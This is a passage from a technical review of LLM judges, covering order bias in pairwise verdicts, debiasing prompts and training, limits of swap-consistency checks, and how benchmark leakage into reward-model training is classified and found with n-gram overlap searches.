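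| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |

Across all 21 judges, the bias column runs from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Norman and colleagues define bias as the distance between the first-slot share and one half, but without ties, that distance cannot exceed half the flip rate, as the formula in the previous section shows. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 18.9% would allow at most 0.095. The published numbers fit better if they are the difference between primacy and recency, which can be as large as the flip rate. In that case, nearly all of Qwen 3 8B's flips favored the same slot.

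Under either definition, a judge can have a low bias figure and still flip often. MiniMax M2.7 flipped about as often as Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, but its reported bias is about a tenth as large because its flips were split almost evenly between the two slots. Some of these flips were probably noise, since MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest test-retest reliability of the 17 judges, at 0.888.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest test-retest reliability in the group on MT-Bench, at 0.992 and 0.988, but they also had the two largest bias figures of all 21 judges. A team that checked only test-retest reliability would have ranked these two first.

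Newer and larger models generally did better, with exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no measurable order bias, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had a strong one. GPT-5.4-mini had a smaller reported bias than GPT-5.4 (0.013 against 0.083), but it flipped more often on both benchmarks, and nearly twice as often on JudgeBench (19.6% against 10.5%).

These results mostly come from judges with their built-in reasoning switched off, so the flip rates could be different with reasoning on. Norman and colleagues switched it off to make the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. The exceptions are two Gemini Pro models, which kept a small reasoning budget of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and possibly GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.7, for which the settings list no restriction.

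There is little evidence on whether more reasoning makes order effects larger or smaller. When Xu and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium on a set of short stories, its bias toward certain rubric positions became much weaker, but it grew slightly again at high effort. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared pairwise judges with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Leaving out the reasoning reduced the most extreme order effects, even where the average effect grew.

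Some test sets produce flip rates well above 10%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of open-weight judges, swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of all pairs. The rate ranged from 42.1% for the Qwen judge to 78.8% for the Gemma judge. A judge that ignored the answers and picked the first slot with probability q would flip on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs. A flip rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of 0.88, so a ranking from Gemma that used only one order for each pair would mostly reflect which answer came first.

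The same judge can show very different order effects on different datasets. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 12.3% of MT-Bench pairs and had a modest reported bias of 0.041. On SummEval, Zhang and colleagues counted hundreds of flips for it, nearly all toward the second slot. The two teams used different prompts as well as different texts, so either could explain the difference.

### How the prompt layout changes the favoured slot

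Zarei and colleagues deliberately varied the layout. They had four open-weight models summarise each of 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025. Judges tend to prefer longer summaries, so the team first removed most of the differences in length. A program counted the words in each draft and sent the draft back to the model until it was within 10% of the target, which was a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary won 74% of comparisons before this step and 57% afterwards.

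Four judges then each compared all 1,200 pairs of summaries of the same article in both orders, once with the article before the two summaries and once with it after them. With ties not allowed, flip rates ranged from 24% to 53%. In each pair of numbers below, the bold one is for the summary slot next to the article.

| Judge | Article first: primacy / recency | Summaries first: primacy / recency |
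|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | **52.3%** / 1.0% | 7.2% / **25.5%** |
| GPT-4o-mini | **10.7%** / 17.3% | 10.2% / **35.8%** |
| GPT-5-mini | **15.4%** / 11.7% | 8.4% / **40.2%** |
| GPT-OSS-120b | **19.3%** / 5.9% | 11.3% / **12.3%** |

The slot next to the article had the higher rate in seven of the eight cases, although the difference was only one point for GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first. The clearest example is DeepSeek-V3.1, which strongly favoured the first summary when the article came first and the second summary when the article came last. Someone who had tested only one layout would have concluded that it always favours the same slot.

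The cause is unclear. Zarei and colleagues cite research showing that language models make the best use of information at the start and end of a long prompt, and other research showing that their attention mechanism favours earlier text. Neither finding explains these results well. When the article comes first, the second summary is nearer the end of the prompt, and when the summaries come first, the first summary is at the very start. A preference for the start and end would therefore favour the summary further from the article, but most judges favoured the nearer one. A preference for earlier text cannot explain why judges mostly favoured the second summary when the summaries came first. Judges may find it easier to check a summary against an article right next to it, but the experiment did not test this.

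The rule that judges favour the summary next to the article may also be fragile. Adding a tie option to the summaries-first prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's first-slot share from 37.2% to 59.5%, even though the model hardly ever declared a tie. This small change in wording made it favour the summary further from the article instead.

On tasks without a source article, the direction of the order effect varies by judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, estimated the slot preference of eight LLM judges. Most favoured the second version, but Llama-4-Maverick favoured the first. Only GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference in either test condition, although its bias was among the larger ones in Norman and colleagues' study. The direction measured on one task or with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the direction on another task or with another prompt.

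### Does position decide when quality does not?

A common explanation for order effects is that a judge falls back on position when it can't tell which answer is better. The Bradley-Terry model with a position term also predicts that position changes more verdicts when the answers are close, but it does so with a constant slot preference and no fallback. Suppose a judge's slot preference b is always 0.5 on the model's log-odds scale. If two answers are equally good, each wins 62% of the time from the first slot and 38% from the second, a gap of 24 percentage points. If one answer is stronger by 3 on the same scale, it wins 97% of the time from the first slot and 92% from the second, a gap of 5 percentage points.

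Usami and colleagues' test, described in the previous section, supports this. When the two answers were equally good, Llama-3.1-8B picked the same slot in both orders on nearly every pair.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, and found that judges were more consistent when one model's answers were much better than its opponent's. But they measured the quality gap using the same verdicts. A model's win rate was its share of consistent wins plus half of its ties and flips, and the gap was the distance between that win rate and 50%. If w is the share of consistent wins, l the share of consistent losses and f the share of flips, then without ties:

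win rate = w + f / 2

gap = |w − l| / 2, which is at most (w + l) / 2

Since w + l is the judge's consistency, the gap is at most half of it. A judge that flips on 60% of pairs cannot show a gap above 0.2, however much better one model really is. The calculation itself therefore creates some of the link between quality and consistency. Testing that link properly would need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings.

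Zarei and colleagues measured how similar the two summaries in each pair were, which does not depend on the verdicts, and assumed that similar summaries are harder to tell apart. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, pairs whose verdict flipped when the order was swapped averaged 0.876, and consistent pairs averaged 0.868. A second measure, based on sentence structure, gave 0.375 and 0.371. These differences are negligible, which seems to count against the explanation that verdicts flip because the summaries are hard to tell apart.

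Zarei and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because all the summaries were so alike that nearly every pair was a close call. The test also has a simpler problem, which is that it measures how similar two summaries are rather than how close they are in quality. Two nearly identical summaries can differ in quality because one gets a key number wrong, and two very different summaries can be equally good. The result shows that similarity predicts flips poorly in this dataset, but it gives little evidence about the effect of quality.

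Another of their experiments fits the explanation better. The judges wrote an analysis of each summary, then compared the summaries on four separate criteria, with ties allowed. The median disagreement between the two orders was 42.7% for informativeness and 4.0% for fluency. The judges mostly called the two summaries equal on fluency, but for informativeness they had to weigh which facts mattered more, and they more often picked a winner in one order that they did not pick in the other.

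In Norman and colleagues' results, 13 of the 17 judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, as expected, since JudgeBench is meant to be harder. But the other four flipped less often, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are also the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, at about 96%.

This makes sense if difficulty depends on the judge. A judge that can solve a JudgeBench problem can easily tell the correct answer from the incorrect one, while on MT-Bench it often has to choose between two acceptable answers. GPT-4o-mini can't solve most of the JudgeBench problems, so the two answers look about equally convincing to it, and its flip rate triples from 12.7% to 38.0%.

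The pattern has exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 92% of the time on JudgeBench but flipped twice as often there as on MT-Bench, while GPT-5.4 was right 81% of the time and flipped slightly less. Accuracy and flip rate are also mathematically linked, because a judge that flips on a JudgeBench pair is right in one order and wrong in the other.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) looked for signs of indecision inside three small Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B as they judged 534 JudgeBench pairs. The judges always chose the most probable next word, so repeating the same prompt on 100 pairs changed no verdicts. Swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the judge. In the original order, the judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it flipped. Accuracy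 on the flipped pairs had to be near 50%, because one of the two verdicts on each pair is always right. The consistent verdicts were right more often than chance, but about a third of them were wrong.

If judges flip when they are undecided, a narrow margin between the probabilities of the two verdicts should predict a flip. Shaik and colleagues measured how well flips could be predicted using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen consistent pair. Random guessing scores 0.5. The margin scored 0.74 for Qwen3-8B and 0.66 for Qwen3-4B, but only 0.58 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. By this measure, indecision explains some flips in the two larger Qwen models and almost none in Llama.

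The judges' internal states held more information. A simple linear classifier was trained to predict flips from the judges' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), recorded just before the verdict. Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.69 to 0.85 on MT-Bench without further training. The activations therefore contain information about whether a verdict is sensitive to order before the model gives it, but the classifier can't show what that information represents or whether it causes the flip.

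The evidence supports the view that position has more influence when a judge detects little difference between two answers, and that how much difference it detects depends on its ability. This helps to explain which pairs flip, but not why one judge has a much stronger slot preference than another, or why moving an article can reverse that preference.

### Human judges

People have order effects too, but it is hard to say whether they are more or less affected than LLM judges. People will remember two answers they have just compared, so a fair test has to show each order to different people. It also needs a noise baseline, because human verdicts vary even when the order stays the same. Zarei and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which human assessors gave inconsistent scores to identical summaries.

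Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates between two language models about who was guilty in a detective story. Side A always spoke first. It accused the real culprit in two of the four stories and an innocent suspect in the other two, so a preference for the first speaker would not by itself make people look like better or worse judges.

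But the speaking order within each story never changed, and each person read only one debate. If most readers of a story sided with A, this could be because A spoke first or because A had the better case. Four stories are too few for differences in the strength of the cases to average out, so this design can't measure a human equivalent of the flip rate.

The experiment does show that people respond to how a case is presented. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received. Across all four techniques, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The team kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one LLM judge, so typical rewrites might have had less effect. Anchoring, the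 technique most closely related to order, had an estimated effect of 9.2 points, but the interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the true effect could be zero.

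## What swapping, ties and debiasing prompts correct, and what they cost

Teams commonly deal with an order effect in pairwise judging in one of four ways. They can judge each pair once in a random order. They can also judge every pair in both orders and then average the two verdicts, count a pair as a tie if its verdict flips, or drop the pairs that flip. All four methods stop the order from systematically favouring one of the models being compared, but they differ in cost, precision and which pairs contribute to the result.

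### Four rules applied to the same verdicts

Suppose a judge that cannot declare ties compares answers from models X and Y to 200 questions in both orders. X wins in both orders on 80 questions and Y on 40. On another 60 questions the judge picks the first answer both times, and on the remaining 20 it picks the second both times. X would have won 70% of the comparisons if its answer had always come first and 50% if it had always come second.

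| Rule | Calls | X's win rate | Standard error | Questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call in random order | 200 | 60% on average | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Both orders, averaged | 400 | 60% | 2.6 points | 200 |
| Both orders, a flip counts as half a win | 400 | 60% | 2.6 points | 200 |
| Both orders, flips dropped | 400 | 67% | 4.3 points | 120 |

The second and third rules give the same result because a flipped pair gives each model one win out of two. They differ only if the judge returns probabilities, or if the team scores a tie as something other than half a win.

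Randomizing the order of the answers turns the bias into noise. This rule needs the fewest judgments per question, and it can be the most precise for a given total number of judgments. With 400 different questions judged once each, the standard error would be 2.4 points, slightly lower than with 200 questions judged twice. Random order works for a leaderboard, where only the average matters, but less well for best-of-N sampling or training, where each verdict matters and may still depend on the order. It also can't measure the flip rate, because each question is judged in only one order.

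Dropping the flipped pairs changes the question being asked, because most of them are close calls. The pairs that remain make the better model look further ahead than it is, and the Bradley-Terry model with a position term shows by how much. With a quality gap d and a slot preference b, the stronger answer wins with probability q₁ = sigmoid(d + b) from the first slot and q₂ = sigmoid(d − b) from the second. If the two calls are independent, the odds that a consistent pair went to the stronger answer are:

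q₁q₂ / ((1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)) = e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

Dropping the verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped cancels the slot preference but doubles the measured gap between the answers. With a gap of 0.5, the better answer would win 62% of the time under an unbiased judge, but it wins 73% of the verdicts that remain.

The rule for counting flips also affects a judge's benchmark score. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60% of items, wrong in both on 10%, and flips on 30%. Its accuracy is 75% if a flip counts as half right, 60% if a flip counts as wrong (the JudgeBench rule), and 86% if flips are dropped.

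With more than two answers, covering every order soon takes too many judgments, since four answers can appear in 24 orders. Four rotations put each answer in each position once, but each answer still comes right after the same answer in three of them.

### Averaging probabilities or logits

A program can also average the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" instead of its verdicts. If the gap is 0.5 and the judge has a strong slot preference of 2, it gives the better answer a probability of 0.924 in the first slot and 0.182 in the second. The mean is 0.553, while an unbiased judge would give 0.622.

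The mean still favours the better answer. In the first slot, the better answer wins with probability 0.924, compared with 1 − 0.182 = 0.818 for the weaker answer. In general, the mean is above one half if sigmoid(d + b) is greater than sigmoid(b − d), which holds for any positive d.

But the margin over one half has shrunk from 0.122 to 0.053. The loss grows with the slot preference b. The mean would be 0.616 with b = 0.5 and 0.523 with b = 3. Two judges that measure the same quality difference can therefore produce very different margins, and in a panel that averages probabilities, the judge with the stronger slot preference has less influence.

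Averaging the logits avoids this. The logits here are 2.5 and −1.5, and their mean of 0.5 converts back to a probability of 0.622. The correction is exact only if the slot preference shifts the logit by the same amount in both orders. It is also sensitive to small changes in probabilities near 0 and 1. If an answer gets 0.999 in one order and 0.001 in the other, averaging either the probabilities or the logits gives 0.5. If the first probability is 0.9999 instead, the mean probability barely changes, but the mean logit now converts to 0.76.

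Such extreme probabilities are common when a judge writes out its reasoning first, because the verdict is nearly settled by the end of the explanation. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it.

The same study tested whether to combine the two orders before or after choosing a verdict, though it did not try combining logits. Llama-3.1-8B compared RewardBench answers and could declare a tie. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two, with a flipped pair counted as a tie worth half a point, gave an accuracy of 56.7%. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. Both methods score the same when the two verdicts agree, so the whole gain came from pairs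 on which they differed, where the judge's probabilities still showed which answer it favoured more strongly.

The gain was smaller when the prompt offered no tie (68.9% to 74.2%), and GPT-4o gained almost nothing (88.4% to 88.6%). Counting flips as ties therefore seems to discard the most information with weak judges. But naming a winner on every disputed pair overstates how sure the judge is, and in the test with ties it raised the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the average as a number instead of rounding it to a verdict gave about the same accuracy and an error of 0.21 to 0.22.

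### An Equal option and written reflection

Another approach is to change the prompt so that fewer verdicts depend on the order. Zarei and colleagues tested an Equal option and a reflection step, separately and together, on their length-matched news summaries. In the reflection step, the judge analyses each summary on its own without naming a winner. The same two analyses then go into the prompt in both orders. Each article has four summaries, so reflection adds four analyses to the twelve comparisons, which increases the number of calls by about a third.

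The judges compared the summaries on factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The table shows total order disagreement (flips plus one-sided ties) when the summaries came before the article.

| Judge | Neither | Equal option only | Reflection only | Both | Consistent winner with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.2% | 61.1% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | 52.8% | 34.5% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
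| GPT-OSS-120b | 34.1% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.5% | 48.0% | 30.9% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

Across both layouts, the two changes together cut disagreement by 44% to 65%, but they also removed many verdicts that did not depend on the order. GPT-OSS-120b, for example, picked a consistent winner on 65.9% of pairs before the changes and 23.6% after. In all eight combinations of judge and layout, this share fell by about half or more, to between 9% and 29%. Most of the other pairs became stable ties.

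Some of those ties are probably correct. All the summaries came from strong language models, so they may differ little in fluency, where 59% to 98% of pairs were stable ties. Real differences are more likely in informativeness, and there GPT-OSS-120b still picked a consistent winner in about 65% of pairs. But Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgements, so nobody knows how many of the tied summaries really differ.

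A large fall in disagreement can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell from 82% to 36%, but among pairs where it still named a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot twice 51% of the time. Zarei and colleagues call this share the tie-adjusted bias. Random guessing would give 50%. For GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, the share was between 7% and 21%.

Adding an Equal option by itself can increase disagreement between the two orders. In the setup shown above, DeepSeek-V3.1's flips fell from 37.5% to 22.1% of pairs, but another 25.8% became one-sided ties, so total disagreement rose. When a pair is near the boundary between a tie and a narrow win, the judge can call it a tie in one order and a win in the other. When the judges gave a single overall verdict instead of four, adding the option increased total disagreement in six of the eight settings.

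The evidence for reflection is weaker than for the Equal option. Zarei and colleagues ran each condition once and compared the changes in flip rate with a cautious allowance for noise and prompt wording. The change exceeded this allowance in all 16 comparisons that added an Equal option to per-criterion judging, but in only 6 of the 16 that added reflection. The rate of ties also depends on the judge's settings. In a small side test with overall verdicts, GPT-OSS-120b called 12.7% of comparisons equal at low reasoning effort and 2.3% at high effort.

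### When a debiasing prompt hides real differences

To find out whether a tie is a success or a loss, researchers need pairs whose true relation they know. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built such a test for a different bias, the tendency to prefer answers that display citations. One answer in each pair has source labels or quoted evidence and the other is plain. The pairs come in three kinds:

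- Equivalent pairs have the same content, so the right verdict is a tie.
- Correctness conflicts contain one right and one wrong answer.
- Quality conflicts have the same correct final answer twice, but one answer supports it better.

The quality conflicts include 100 pairs with a moderate gap, in which the cited answer leaves out a step needed to reach the conclusion. Both human annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. In another 100 pairs, the gap is so small that the annotators mostly called a tie.

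Zhao and colleagues then wrote five increasingly strict prompts. Level 0 only asks for the better answer. Level 1 warns the judge not to prefer an answer just because it looks cited. Level 2 says to ignore citation formatting, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information. Level 3 puts correctness first and lets the judge break ties by how complete the support is. Level 4 requires a tie whenever both final answers are correct.

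With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the cited copy on 85.8% of equivalent pairs built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With the strict prompt, it declared a tie every time. Accuracy on correctness conflicts stayed at 93% or above in the settings that Zhao and colleagues report. The strict prompt has a drawback on pairs with a moderate quality gap, which a team would miss if it tested only the other two kinds of pair. This table gives the share of verdicts for the better answer on pairs with a moderate gap. Nearly all the other verdicts are ties.

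| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 96.5% |

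Zhao and colleagues call this resolution loss, meaning that the judge stops favouring the wrong feature but also stops detecting real differences. The collapse at level 4 is unsurprising, because that prompt requires the judge to ignore the kind of difference these pairs contain. Level 3 is more informative because it explicitly allows the judge to prefer the better-supported answer, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 still called a tie on 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma-3-12B on 57%.

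The mildest warning looks like the best of the five. On pairs with a very small gap, GPT-5.5 picked the slightly worse cited answer 50.5% of the time at level 0 and never at level 1. The same warning worsened results by at most three points on pairs with moderate gaps.

The two-step method, called TRACE, removes the citations instead of asking the judge to ignore them. The first call turns both answers into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts, the reasoning that links them and any missing support. The second call compares the records without seeing the original answers. This recovered 96.5% to 100% of the verdicts for the better answer, at about four times the tokens and more than five times the price of a single call. But the first call may already do much of the judging, because it has to identify missing support, and the study does not measure each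 step's contribution separately.

Prompts meant to reduce order effects also need testing on answers that really differ in quality. A prompt that produces more ties can lower the flip rate, just as it can lower the preference for citations, but neither figure shows whether the judge still detects real differences. In an order test on RewardBench 2, described earlier, Usami and colleagues' strict tie prompt made the judge miss some of them. The size of the loss does not carry over to order effects, because it depends on the wording of these particular prompts.

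The remedies for citation bias only partly apply to order bias. A program can strip citations from an answer, but two answers in one prompt always have some order. The nearest equivalent is to analyse each answer separately, as in the reflection step, or to use pointwise scoring. Swapping the answers reverses order bias, so averaging over both orders can cancel it. Swapping doesn't remove a citation's influence, because the citation stays with its answer.

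Telling a judge to ignore the order of the responses does not reliably remove position bias. The pairwise prompts published with *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* instruct the judge not to let the order influence its decision. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts still depended on the order so often that its accuracy differed by 16 points depending on how the verdicts from the two orders were combined. The study did not test the same prompts without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

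### Training a judge to ignore order

Developers who train their own judge can include every labelled pair twice, once in each order, keeping the label with the same answer. Position then carries no information about which answer is better, so preferring one position can no longer reduce the training loss. In reinforcement learning, developers can also have the judge compare each pair in both orders and reward it only when the two verdicts agree. The reward has to depend on correctness too, because otherwise a judge could earn the full reward by always declaring a tie or always picking the longer answer.

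Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to resist twelve biases at once, including order bias. For most of the biases, they had GPT-4o write new answers that were wrong but had a misleading feature, such as a confident tone or extra length. For order bias, they changed the positions of the existing answers. They trained the judge first on a small set of GPT-4o's explanations, then on the pairs with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded each correct verdict and penalised bad formatting, but did not separately reward consistency.

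The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong once the bias is introduced. Training lowered it from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the bias data lowered it to 20.7%, so ordinary practice at judging accounts for more than a third of the improvement.

It is unclear how much of this applies to order, because the results after training include no separate figure for it. The measure also counts primacy flips but misses recency flips, because the better answer comes first in the original version of each order test and second in the altered version. A judge that favours the second slot cannot lose a correct verdict when the better answer moves there.

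Two other results suggest caution. After training, the judge was right on 77.4% of the altered items but only 72.1% of the originals. In many of the tests the misleading feature appears on the worse answer, so the judge may have learned to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. Zhou and colleagues also ran four general benchmarks, counting a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders. The judge trained with bias data scored slightly lower on all four than the one trained without it, for example 49.7% against 53.4% on JudgeBench. If the bias data had made the judge much more consistent across orders, its scores should have been higher, unless a loss of accuracy elsewhere cancelled the gain.

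### Why a consistent verdict can still be wrong

After any of these remedies, it is tempting to treat a verdict that survives the swap as correct. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A sound judge picks the same answer in both orders.
2. This judge picked the same answer in both orders.
3. So the order did not determine its verdict.
4. If the order did not determine the verdict, the quality of the answers did.
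5. A judge that goes by quality recognises the better answer.
6. So the verdict is right.

The first premise, that sound judges are consistent, is true, but it doesn't imply that consistent judges are sound. Step 3 is a reasonable rule of thumb, although a judge that guesses will also agree with itself on half of all pairs.

Step 4 is false whenever the judge responds to something else that moves with the answer, such as citations. Given two equivalent answers, GPT-5.5 picked the copy with citations about 86% of the time in each order, and the two rates differed by only 2.7 points. It must therefore have picked that copy in both orders on at least 72% of the pairs. Those verdicts survived the swap but were wrong, because the correct verdict was a tie.

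Length can also make a judge lose correct verdicts. Auto-J-13B, which was trained specifically as a judge, lost 15.5% of its correct verdicts in Zhou and colleagues' order test and 73.8% when they made the worse answer longer and the better one shorter.

Step 5 fails when the judge lacks the knowledge or skill to tell which answer is better. Zhou and colleagues separate these errors from biases, citing a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36. Swapping the answers does not correct these errors, which may be why about a third of the consistent verdicts in Shaik and colleagues' tests were wrong.

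A verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped is stronger evidence if the judge's errors in the two orders are independent. With independent errors, a judge that is right on 70% of calls would be right on 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of its consistent pairs. But a misleading citation or a gap in the judge's knowledge affects both calls. If the judge made exactly the same errors in both orders, every pair would be consistent and only 70% of the verdicts would be right.

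Stricter consistency checks have the same limit. Zarei and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among sets of three summaries with a consistent winner for every pair, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. But a judge that always picked the longest summary would pass both this check and the swap test. When the team combined the results from both orders into one verdict per pair, with ties allowed, agreement between any two of the four judges was still modest (kappa 0.29 to 0.52).

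## What counts as leakage and how overlap searches find it

A swap test cannot reveal leakage, so the most direct check is to search the training data for text from the test. A match alone does not show how much the shared text raised a score, because some kinds should raise it a lot and others hardly at all.

### Six links between training and test data

| Link | What the training data contain | Expected effect on the score |
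|---|---|---|
| Shared preference labels | The test prompt, both answers and the verdict | A large rise |
| Shared answers | One or both test answers, without the test's verdict | Depends on how training treated them |
| Shared prompts | The test prompt with other answers | Small, in either direction |
| Shared template | Other items made by the same recipe | A rise, if the recipe leaves a clue |
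| Divided pairs | Other pairs of answers to the same prompt | A rise |
| Base model exposure | Test material that the base model read before reward training | A rise if it included solutions |

Shared labels are the clearest case. Training pushes the winner's score above the loser's, and the test then checks whether the winner scores higher on the same pair. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much whole leaked test items can raise scores in ordinary language models. It compared a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 15,000 unrelated examples with another trained on 10,000 unrelated examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The first copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the second averaged 53.3%.

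A shared prompt alone should do much less for a scalar reward model. One can write its score for answer y to prompt x as a part that depends only on the prompt and a part that also depends on the answer:

r(x, y) = a(x) + c(x, y)

A benchmark item compares two answers to the same prompt, so a(x) cancels, along with anything the model has learned about the prompt alone. A prompt seen in training can therefore affect the benchmark score only through the answers paired with it in training. If the winning answer correctly solved a math problem, the model may have learned the solution, which would help it judge the benchmark's answers to the same problem. If the training label was wrong, the score could fall.

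Shared answers have a similar effect. An answer that won a comparison in training will probably score well again in the test, which raises accuracy if it is also the right choice there. An answer that appeared only as ordinary training text has no verdict attached, but a worked solution can still help an LLM judge tell which of two answers reaches the correct result.

Training data that shares a template with the test is harder to classify. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models partly on pairs in which a refusal beats a harmful reply, a format RewardBench also uses. A model can learn from such pairs that refusals win, which is a useful lesson unless it holds only on the test, in which case it is a shortcut. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) classes training on similar data as "benchmark-targeted optimization" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where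 test questions, reference answers or hidden tests enter the training data.

Even seeing a test's format can help a model. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters that was trained on the training sets of several benchmarks, using the tests' exact prompts. The model then beat LLaMA-65B, which is fifty times its size, on the RACE-M reading test.

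Base model exposure happens before anyone starts building the evaluator. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found conclusive evidence of it in some base models. Given a few items from a test, these models wrote out other items from it, with answer options and correct answers. Lambert describes a less direct sign: some models improve on a benchmark after reinforcement learning with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about right answers, so the improvement suggests that the base model had already seen something very close to the test.

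A search of the preference data would find neither case. One precaution is to choose benchmarks by release date. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used only benchmarks released at most one month before its base model, which left little time for the items to enter that model's training data.

### Why pairs have to stay with their prompt

Developers can also cause leakage when they set aside part of a preference dataset for testing. Many datasets have several answers to each prompt, and four answers make six pairs. If a developer holds out 10% of all pairs at random, the chance that a test pair's five other pairs from the same prompt are all held out too is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Nearly every test pair therefore shares its prompt with at least one training pair.

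The verdict on a test pair often follows from its siblings in training. Call the four answers A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and suppose A against C is in the test set. If A against B and B against C are both in training, a model that has learned those two verdicts must also score A above C, because it gives each answer a single number. Both pairs are in training 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). For A against D, which can be linked through B, C or both, the chance is 97%. Neighbours in the ranking, such as A and B, have no answer between them, so their verdict never follows from the others.

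Averaged over the six pairs, the training data determines 43% of the test verdicts. A reward model that is right on 70% of pairs from new prompts could then score 13 points higher on the test set, about 83% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.70), assuming it remembers its training labels and all pairs are equally hard.

Splitting by prompt prevents this, because all six pairs then go to the same side. Reworded copies of a prompt and pairs from different turns of one conversation also need to stay together. The problem can arise in real datasets such as WildGuardMix, a safety dataset that Liu and colleagues used, where most prompts come with several refusals and several compliant answers.

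The same care applies when a benchmark reuses public data. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test for reward models from two public datasets, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. Both are part of Preference 700K, a mixture of about 700,000 pairs that many developers train on. Anyone who tests a model trained on this mixture has to find out which prompts from the two datasets it trained on, since the dataset names alone don't show this.

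### An n-gram search step by step

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Overlap searches usually look for n-grams that occur in both the training data and the test, although some teams compare strings of, say, 50 characters instead. According to Lambert, searches for shared 8-grams have found overlap between UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and the TruthfulQA benchmark, and between the NuminaMath training set and the MATH benchmark.

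Nathan Lambert, one of the creators of RewardBench, has published a complete search script under the username natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. It compares RewardBench with the training data of the Skywork reward models, one data source at a time:

1. Take the prompt of every RewardBench item and the first message of every training conversation. The script ignores the answers and the labels.
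2. Split each prompt into words and list every run of 7 to 13 consecutive words.
3. Build a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each run, and fill in how often the run occurs in the prompt.
4. For each combination of a test prompt and a training prompt, multiply their two counts for every run and add up the products. The sum is the overlap score.
5. Flag every training prompt that scores above zero against any test prompt, and delete the pair it belongs to.

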